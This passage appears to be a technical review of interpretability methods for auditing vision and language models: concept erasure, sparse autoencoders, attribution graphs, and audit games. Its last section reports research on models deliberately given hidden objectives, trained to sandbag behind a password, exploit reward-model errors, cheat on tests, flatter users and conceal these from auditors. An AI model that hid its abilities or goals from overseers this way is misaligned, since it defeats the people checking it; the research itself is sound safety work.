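Shortcuts seem especially likely to be redundant with one another, since the cues that identify a hospital's images appear together in training. This may have been true of the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues studied. Swapping the side letters left the infected patient's score above 98 per cent, as would happen if other cues were enough to produce it.

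Deleting concepts one after another, without restoring them, shows that some of them matter but not which ones. For example, a model may produce the same output as long as either the lettering or the border remains. If the auditor deletes the lettering first, the output doesn't change until the border is deleted too, so the whole effect seems to come from the border. In the reverse order, it seems to come from the lettering. The only sure way to find groups of concepts that can substitute for each other is to test concepts in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Thirty concepts form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and more than a billion sets in all.

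### Smallest sets of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for these combinations systematically. They define two kinds of explanation for a model's answer:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the answer when the analyst erases all the others.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the answer when all the others stay.

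"Minimal" means that the set no longer works if any member is left out. For the flagged patient, {lettering} and {border} are both abductive explanations, and {lettering, border} is the only contrastive one. For the model that needs both fluid and an enlarged heart, the pair is the abductive explanation, and each finding alone is a contrastive one.

Any abductive explanation shares at least one concept with any contrastive explanation for the same answer. If it didn't, the analyst could erase the whole contrastive set and leave the abductive set untouched, and the answer would have to both change and stay the same. One of the search algorithms uses this fact, so that each explanation it finds narrows the search for explanations of the other kind.

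Strictly, an abductive explanation must preserve the model's answer whichever other concepts are present. With 30 concepts, checking a single concept could take 2²⁹ runs of the final layers, more than half a billion. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one run by assuming that putting an erased concept back never moves the model away from its original answer. They report empirical support for this assumption, but a concept that counts against a class can violate it. Suppose a picture gets 3 points towards "police van" for livery, 2 for blue lights and −4 for snow, and the model answers "police van" because the total, 1, is above zero. Livery alone gives 3 points and passes the one-run check, but livery with snow gives −1, so livery does not guarantee the answer.

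The method needs no labelled pictures because it gets its concepts from text. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, represents a picture and a matching caption in similar ways. The researchers use captions that mention a concept, such as "harbour", to find a direction for it in CLIP's representation. They convert the vision model's representation into CLIP's with a linear map, erase concepts there, convert the result back and run the vision model's final layers on it.

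The experiments used five image classifiers, 150 to 300 concepts and two datasets, one of animals and objects and one of satellite images. The aim was to find explanations shared by many pictures that a model treated in the same way, such as all the trucks it failed to recognise. In each of the four cases described in detail, five or fewer explanations together covered every picture under at least one method of erasing concepts. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more pictures than longer ones did. This is encouraging for auditors, because a single picture can have hundreds of explanations, too many to read.

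However, "every picture" excludes those for which even the full list of concepts gave no explanation, for example because the conversion had already changed the model's answer. An auditor would need to know how many pictures the researchers excluded and whether those pictures had anything in common.

Some of the results look like shortcuts, since "harbour" alone was enough for some pictures of ships and "forest" for some of deer. Others are harder to believe, such as "fairy" and "coal" being among the five most widely applicable explanations for a version of CLIP that classified satellite images of farmland. The classifier may have learned something strange, or the direction derived from the word "fairy" may stand for something else in satellite images. Canizales and colleagues raise a similar doubt about VGG19, one of their model designs, because its explanations contained more irrelevant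 concepts than those of the other models. They suggest that poor conversion to CLIP's representation may be the cause.

The number of explanations also depended heavily on the erasure method. For correctly classified pictures of cars, the same search procedure found an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per picture with one method, 167 with another and 56 with a third.

### Representations that no picture produces

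These methods give different results partly because there is no single correct way to remove a concept from a representation. Some ways of removing it produce activations that the network would never compute from a real image, so its output on them is poor evidence of how it treats real images.

The toy network makes this easy to see. Suppose that the auditor's list contains livery, with direction (1, 0, 0), and emergency markings, with direction (1, 1, 0). The auditor wants to delete emergency markings from the picture (2, 1, 0.5), which scores 10.5. Three methods give three results:

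| Method | Edited representation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest edit that removes the concept | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Smallest edit that also keeps livery at its original strength | (2, −2, 0.5) | −1.5 |
| Rewrite the picture as a sum of concepts, then drop one | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |

If the network answers "police van" for any score above 2, the first two edits change its answer and the third does not. The auditor could report that the model needs emergency markings or that it doesn't, depending on the method.

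The first row uses Li and colleagues' deletion formula. It disturbs livery, lowering it from 2 to 0.5, because the two directions overlap. It also makes the second number negative, although many networks have layers that output only zeros and positive numbers.

The second row follows Ortho, a method that Canizales and colleagues propose to stop an edit from disturbing other concepts. For a representation z, it computes

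edited z = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

where the columns of C are the concept directions, G⁺ is the (pseudo)inverse of CᵀC, and t lists the strength each concept should have afterwards. That is zero for an erased concept and the original strength for all the others. In the toy network, Ortho does keep livery at 2, but only by pushing the second number down to −2, further from anything a real picture would give. Protecting the named concepts doesn't make the edited representation realistic.

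The third row resembles SPLiCE, a method that first rewrites the representation as a sum of a few concepts in positive amounts. In the toy network this avoids negative numbers but, as with ICE, the rewriting loses half a point before the auditor deletes anything. With VGG19, the loss often changed the prediction before the researchers erased any concepts, so they had to leave SPLiCE out for those models.

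LEACE, another existing method, uses labelled examples to learn a single transformation for all representations. The transformation prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept, while changing the representations as little as possible on average. If only a linear stage follows the layer, that stage can't use the erased concept to tell pictures apart, but nonlinear layers might still recover it. LEACE is also slow when there are many combinations to test. Within the study's time and size limits, Canizales and colleagues found no abductive explanations with it in any of the four cases.

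LEACE can also repeat the probe's error, because it removes every correlation between the representation and the concept's labels. If rulers appear mostly next to melanomas in the examples, the numbers that represent melanoma correlate with the ruler labels, so LEACE alters those numbers too. Erasing "ruler" might then change some diagnoses even though the classifier ignored rulers, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it had used them. The auditor can avoid this by training LEACE on examples in which rulers are equally common with and without melanoma.

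Some simple controls catch the worst cases. The auditor can run the whole procedure without deleting anything and check that the answers stay the same. The auditor can also delete random directions of the same size to see how much damage any edit would do, as DeGrave and colleagues compared the side letters with random patches. Measuring the other concepts before and after the edit shows whether the edit changed them too. Finally, the auditor can check how far the edited representations lie from those of real pictures.

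Editing the picture avoids part of the problem because the network computes its representation from an actual image. This works for a source tag or a ruler, as long as the edit doesn't leave marks of its own. An auditor can't remove a patient's sex from an X-ray this way, so testing that concept depends more on edits inside the model. Even if several erasure methods show that removing sex changes nothing, the auditor still has to remove it together with concepts that could stand in for it, such as body size, before reporting that the model doesn't use it.

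## How much of a language model's computation do learned features cover?

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so an auditor can ask what contributed to the class "police van". A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives every token in its large vocabulary a probability of coming next. A 500-token reply takes 500 such predictions, and the reasons for one may have little to do with the reasons for the next.

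At every position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. A layer's attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) does further computation at a single position. An auditor who decomposes the residual stream at one of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, learns at best what the model represents at that layer, but not how earlier layers produced it or how later layers use it.

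A list of ten or fifty concepts won't be enough either. Many researchers believe that language models represent more features than there are numbers in a layer's representation, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. This is the superposition hypothesis, and it is why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have such large dictionaries. In recent experiments on Gemma-2-2B, each dictionary had 73,728 features for a representation of 2,304 numbers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has trained a related kind of dictionary with 30 million features.

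### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

An SAE works in two steps, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as follows. An encoder turns the representation x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, b_enc and b_dec are constants, and f sets most of the strengths to zero. In the traditional design, training minimises the average of

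squared distance between x and rebuilt x + λ × sum of the strengths

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards sparsity (few features active at once), and λ sets the balance between them. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, BatchTopK fixes the total across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold that a feature must exceed. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 160 features active on a typical token, about 0.2 per cent of its dictionary.

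The sparsity term can make the dictionary differ from the features the model uses. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and the dictionary contains "French" with direction (1, 0), "legal text" with direction (0, 1) and "French legal text" with direction (0.6, 0.8). A sentence from a French contract has the representation (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild it exactly from 3 units of "French" and 4 of "legal text", or from 5 units of the combined feature. The sparsity penalty is 7λ for the first option and 5λ for the second, so training favours the combined feature, even if the model's later layers use "French" and "legal text" separately.

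In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". An auditor who deleted that feature to test whether a model relies on American cities would get the wrong answer for those two. Features can also split into several narrower ones. The same team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew.

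### Ninety-seven per cent of what?

To test a reconstruction, researchers put it in place of the original representation and run the rest of the model, as Kůr and colleagues do to measure fidelity error. For language models, they often report the effect on the loss. This is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. "Loss recovered" compares the reconstruction with removing the layer altogether:

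loss recovered = (loss with layer removed − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with layer removed − original loss)

Suppose the model's loss is 3.0, rising to 3.2 with the reconstruction and to 10.0 with the layer removed. Loss recovered is (10.0 − 3.2) ÷ (10.0 − 3.0), or 97 per cent.

The remaining 0.2 may still reflect a large drop in capability. It means the probability of the correct token is typically 18 per cent lower. If the developer's previous model, trained with a tenth of the computation, also had a loss of 3.2, the auditor would be studying something roughly as capable as that model. Any abilities the new model had gained over the previous one could be in the missing 3 per cent.

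The increase in loss may also be concentrated in a few tokens. If the reconstruction has no effect on 98 per cent of tokens but adds 10 to the loss on each of the other 2 per cent, the average increase is again 0.2. On those tokens, which could be the digits in sums or the names of drugs, the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 22,000.

The score also depends heavily on the comparison, and removing a layer is a drastic one. If the researchers had instead replaced the layer's output with its average value, and the loss had risen only to 5.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 90 per cent. The loss also has the same weakness as the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues. It measures predictions against the real text, so a reconstruction can predict the text well where the model predicts it badly. Measuring the KL divergence between the model's probabilities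 before and after the swap avoids this problem.

### Replacing many layers at once

Loss recovered is usually measured for a single layer. Explaining how a model gets from a prompt to an answer requires features at every layer and the connections between them. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built a "replacement model" for this purpose, which substitutes learned features for the MLPs.

They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs a representation, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts what the MLP will add to the residual stream. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million.

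When the largest dictionary replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. To exclude trivial predictions, the test used only prompts on which the original model was correct but less than 80 per cent confident. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, but auditors are seldom interested in trivial predictions.

The reconstruction error in the same dictionary was only about 11.5 per cent on average, with 88 features active per token. Errors compound because each layer of the replacement model works from the slightly wrong output of the layers before it. If each of the 17 layers with an MLP had an independent 4 per cent chance of changing the prediction, only half of the predictions would stay the same. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, with 235 features active.

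Even the 50 per cent figure covers only part of the computation. Half of the replacement model's predictions match the original's when only the MLPs are replaced and the attention layers are kept. The figure also counts only whether the top token matches. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a language model's network, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the most likely tokens in the output distribution. Matching those tokens may therefore require much less of the network than matching all the probabilities.

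### Error nodes

A replacement model that gives the wrong answer can't explain how the original model got the right one. So when Ameisen and colleagues study a particular prompt, they add back the exact difference between the MLP's output and the features' prediction at each layer and position. They also fix the attention patterns (which earlier tokens the model draws on) at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

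As with the residual in MCD, this would be true of any dictionary, however bad. The correction appears in the explanation as "error nodes", which influence later features and the output but have no inputs. The explanation doesn't show what these nodes represent or what caused them.

The explanation is an attribution graph, a network of arrows that runs from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. An arrow's strength is its source's activation multiplied by a weight, and the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to that feature's input. In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym of the fictional National Digital Analytics Group with "DAG". Arrows run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word, and from those features to the output.

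Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute size of each effect, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The completeness score is the share of these inputs that come from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that traces back to the prompt instead of to an error node.

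In an example graph with one feature, the output gets 80 per cent of its input from the feature and 20 per cent from an error node. The feature gets 75 per cent of its own input from the prompt and 25 per cent from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt, which is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.60. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the score is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) ÷ 1.8, or 0.78.

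Ameisen and colleagues report scores for a real prompt, comparing their cross-layer features with ordinary transcoders trained separately for each layer. Both dictionaries had 10 million features.

| Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores differ widely, because influence that passes through more steps is more likely to start at an error node. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If a fifth of the influence is lost at each step, about 60 per cent remains after 2.3 steps and 44 per cent after 3.7. The replacement score is more relevant to an auditor who wants to know what in the prompt caused an answer.

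The full graph can have millions of arrows, so researchers prune it before reading it. For another acronym, the default pruning left 55 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70, while a milder setting left 236 nodes, with a score of 0.87. The published diagrams show only selected parts of these pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour those parts account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull features such as "this is a math problem".

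### What a high graph score can miss

The scores don't cover anything the graph wasn't designed to show. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model drew on one token and not another. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, it chose (B), 1945. The graph linked the answer to a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They report many cases in which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

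The attribution graph also omits inactive features, even though their inactivity can determine an answer. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports "can't answer" features that Haiku suppresses when a question mentions a familiar person. To explain why the model made up an answer, an analyst has to find out why those features were inactive.

Coverage can be especially poor on the inputs that matter most to an auditor. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with jumbled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. They suspect that the dictionary does badly on text unlike its training data, which people often write on purpose to get around a model's safeguards.

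Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs match how the model uses features, by switching off a feature and measuring the effect on others. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs, which is good evidence that the connections in the graphs are real. But when they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the results agreed reasonably well one layer later (with a cosine similarity of about 0.8) and then diverged in later layers. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error, but agreement on the direction of the effects got slightly worse and the errors in their size grew. A developer who reports a larger dictionary and better coverage may therefore have a less faithful explanation.

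### Would random features score as well?

Coverage scores for image concepts mean little unless they are compared with scores for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues made similar comparisons for SAEs, starting with artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

They generated lists of 100 numbers by adding together an average of 20 out of 3,200 random directions, which were the true features. They then trained four SAE designs and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. They counted a feature as recovered if a direction in the dictionary closely matched it.

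When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. However, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, so dictionaries with the same score can be very different. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. If the same is true of real models, SAEs will tend to miss rare features, which could include those behind a hidden fault that appears only in unusual circumstances.

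When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the problem was solvable, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about two thirds of the variance. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would be harder.

Real models have no list of true features to check against, so the team made SAEs that were partly random. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's directions stayed at their random starting values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the dictionary's directions could move but had to stay close to their starting values. The team trained these and ordinary SAEs on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B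 and compared them on four tests. The probing and editing tests followed SAEBench, a 2025 collection of tests for SAEs.

- Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the representation.
- In the description test, a language model writes a short description of a feature, and another uses it to guess which texts activate the feature. Random guessing scores 0.5.
- In the probing test, a simple classifier tries to recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the best single feature. Random guessing again scores 0.5.
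- In the editing test, the researchers change features to alter one fact and check that related facts stay the same. They might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

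These results are less damaging to SAEs than they look in the table. The close matches on variance and editing come from the soft-frozen version, which had a good deal of room to learn because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. With fully random dictionary directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7 on the description test. Ordinary SAEs clearly learn something that these versions don't.

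The probing result is harder to dismiss. In one comparison, a dictionary with fully random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues think the dictionary's size explains part of this, because among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. An auditor who searches a large dictionary for a nationality feature will therefore probably find a candidate, even if the model has no such feature. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, and suggest requiring new designs to beat the partly random versions by a wide margin.

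They also cite two earlier findings in support. Heap and colleagues (2025) reported that SAEs can find interpretable features in transformers with random, untrained weights. However sensible these features look, they can't reflect anything the model has learned. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so two auditors could apply the same method to the same model and get different lists of concepts.

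### The dispute over practical value

A dictionary could be useful even if it is incomplete and partly arbitrary. But Korznikov and colleagues cite several 2025 studies, including those by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind and by Wu and colleagues, in which SAEs underperformed on practical tasks. Others found that SAE features generalised poorly from one task to another.

Such results are less surprising when the analyst already knows which concept to look for. With labelled examples, a linear probe can learn the best direction for that concept, while an SAE is trained to reconstruct representations and may split the concept across dozens of features. The results are only weak evidence against using SAEs to find concepts that nobody had thought to label, which is the use Peng and colleagues recommend.

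*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* describes a classifier that uses the structure of attribution graphs to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning is wrong. The structure was highly predictive, so a graph with many error nodes can still help detect mistakes. But mistakes in different kinds of task produced different patterns, so a classifier built for one kind may not work on another.

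Both sides can be right, because a dictionary with gaps can be good enough for finding a suspicious feature but not for showing that a model has none. (Auditors have tried the first on models with deliberately planted faults.)

### Concepts a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presents a method that covers much less of a model's representation, but the part it covers has a clearer function. Gurnee and colleagues used it to look for concepts that a model is ready to mention, even if it never does. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

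For every token in the vocabulary, the Jacobian lens finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. It does this by calculating how small changes at a given layer affect the final layer, then averaging the results over 1,000 prompts. Averaging separates the model's general readiness to produce a token from influences on the output that are specific to one context. The J-space is the part of a representation that a few of these directions can reconstruct.

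When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, so the model was using the concept and not just encoding it.

Typically about 25 of the J-space's directions were active at once, and they never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in a representation beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Yet the J-space had a large effect on this kind of reasoning. The researchers built representations of unspoken intermediate steps, such as "spider", without using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials.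 Swapping the outside part did so in 28 per cent of trials, and this fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

Variance explained is therefore a poor measure of how much of a model's reasoning an explanation covers. An SAE that explains 85 per cent of the variance leaves out 15 per cent, which is more than the entire J-space accounts for. The two figures come from different models, and SAEs do find some features in the J-space. But we can't rule out from the score alone that the SAE misses the part the model uses to work out an answer in several steps.

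Gurnee and colleagues tested what the J-space does by removing its ten strongest directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that required an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. Translation, summaries and sonnets also got much worse. Answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a given passage were almost unaffected, and most predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. Anthropic says that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does.

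On mathematics problems, removing the J-space hurt the model's performance much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This suggests that written reasoning and the J-space can hold the same intermediate results, so an auditor who reads only the text may miss steps that the model didn't need to write down.

A concept can also appear in the J-space without the model using it there. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been present in the J-space in both tasks, but the model relied on it there only to name the author.

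The lens also gives unreadable results in roughly the first third of the layers, and it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all harmful reasoning passes through the J-space, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it, as continuing a Spanish text does. An auditor who finds no sign of deception in the J-space therefore cannot rule out well-practised deception.

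## Do audits based on internal features find faults planted in a model?

To test whether explanations help auditors catch faults, researchers train a model to have a known fault, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the auditors find it.

Case studies where an explanation exposed a fault, such as the source tag on the horse pictures, show that a method can work. They don't show how often it works, because researchers seldom write up the models in which they looked for faults and found none. In a planted-fault test, researchers already know what the fault is, so they can also count how often the method misses it.

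The test also needs clean models, because an auditor who declared every model faulty would catch every planted fault. Suppose a method flags 80 per cent of faulty models and 60 per cent of clean ones, and one model in ten is faulty. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 80 faulty ones and 540 clean ones, so only 13 per cent of the flagged models are faulty. Of the 380 models that pass, 20 are faulty, so passing the audit only lowers the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to 5.

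### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on image classifiers that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised ten breeds of dog. They planted a shortcut, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, in the training images of one class.

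They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut by adding it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model faulty if more than 85 per cent of these pictures moved to the shortcut's class. In a clean model, fewer than 10 per cent moved, for any of the three shortcuts and any class.

The test used TCAV, Kim and colleagues' concept method, which scores a class's sensitivity to a CAV. For bone age, the ordinary concepts were parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers also tested a concept for the tag or the stripes, its score exposed the faulty model. TCAV did not detect the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the ordinary concepts, as an auditor who didn't suspect the shortcut would, a statistical test could not distinguish the scores of faulty models from those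 of clean ones, whichever shortcut they had planted.

TCAV at least avoided false alarms here. Rane and colleagues got more false alarms from CAVs when the pictures used for the audit themselves linked the shortcut to the diagnosis. Heatmaps did worse. The researchers compared heatmaps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For one common type of heatmap, the faulty dog-breed models averaged 0.71 and the clean ones 0.76, which made the clean models seem slightly more reliant on the tag.

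Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
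| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and TCAV. Without a warning, TCAV and heatmaps lowered its rating by a point compared with no explanation. That drop might make a careful buyer ask more questions, but it wouldn't stop a sale. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, so professional auditors might do better.

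A method that discovers its own concepts might catch shortcuts that nobody suspects. The researchers tried the first step of one such method, ACE, which is to cut pictures into regions. This step isolated the tag in only a quarter of the pictures and didn't work for the stripes or the blur. They did not test MCD or SAEs, which search the model's representation instead. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, claiming in its full title that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

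### The hidden-objective exercise

The best-known audit of a language model with a planted fault is described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the network that scores answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams with different kinds of access to the model looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

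It is unclear how much of this success is due to the SAE. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit the inspection of active SAE features, but they also describe SAEs as one of several techniques in the game. Others were behavioural, such as making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when speaking as an assistant. Access to the training data could also help, because the data can contain a plain description of the fault.

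If a team with several tools succeeds, the result is evidence for the tools in combination. Measuring what the SAE added would require repeating the search with and without it, and people can't repeat a search once they know the answer. Four teams are also too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if all four had had the same access, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 19 and 99 per cent.

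### When some of the models are innocent

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game designed to measure false alarms as well. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during an evaluation. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these two models still had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

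The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, a sandbagger. They missed the other sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models.

The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts and correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model. But the red team's odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors found it hard to decide when to trust the probes. In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the benign models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

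Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after revealing the answers. The SAEs showed some promise, but the researchers found no strong evidence that the blue team would have won with them. The game was deliberately hard, since the red team knew which methods it had to defeat. It resembles an audit of a dishonest developer more than one of a developer who made an honest mistake.

### Comparing audits with and without internal tools

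To repeat the search many times, researchers replace human auditors with a language model that starts afresh on each run. AuditBench contains 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on programming tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours by training each model on either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, with either a weaker or a stronger method.

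The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each of the 13 set-ups 16 times on every target model.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which is purely behavioural, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It uses a second model to write many opening passages, which the target continues as plain text, outside the chat format. Two other behavioural tools that also used a second model to write varied inputs reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. SAE features helped little with any type of target.

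One of the study's case studies, taken alone, would overstate the benefit of SAE features, which almost disappeared across the benchmark. It involved one of several models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. Two of the behavioural tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

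A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the auditor. On models that cheated on programming tests, the SAE produced features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good lead, but the auditor, Haiku, then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable auditor might have followed the lead, so the SAE's poor result may be partly due to Haiku.

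The comparison was also not ideal for SAEs because their dictionary came from the original Llama model, at a single layer, and the auditor saw features from 50 fixed prompts. If later training had created a new direction in the representation, this dictionary might have had no feature for it. AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms, because every target had a planted behaviour. An auditor who always guessed "flattery" and nine other common faults would succeed on some models without any investigation.

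In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a narrower task with less room for lucky guesses. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about up to four of ten facts in the prompt. For example, a model might answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The auditor saw ten questions with the model's answers, worked out a rule, and used it to predict the model's other answers.

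Their main concern was that an internal tool can look useful when the model would simply have explained itself if asked. They therefore trained some models to give a true explanation, some to give a false one that cited irrelevant facts, and some to give none. They also proved a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in the best possible accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information (in nats) that the tool's output gives about the model's answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the question, the ten examples and the model's explanation. If I is zero, the tool cannot help the auditor predict the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that the auditor predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

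| What the auditor had besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The most useful internal tool was relevance patching, which estimates how strongly each fact influences the answer by working backwards through the network from the output. SAE features and circuit tracing, which builds attribution graphs like those of Ameisen and colleagues, gave no reliable benefit.

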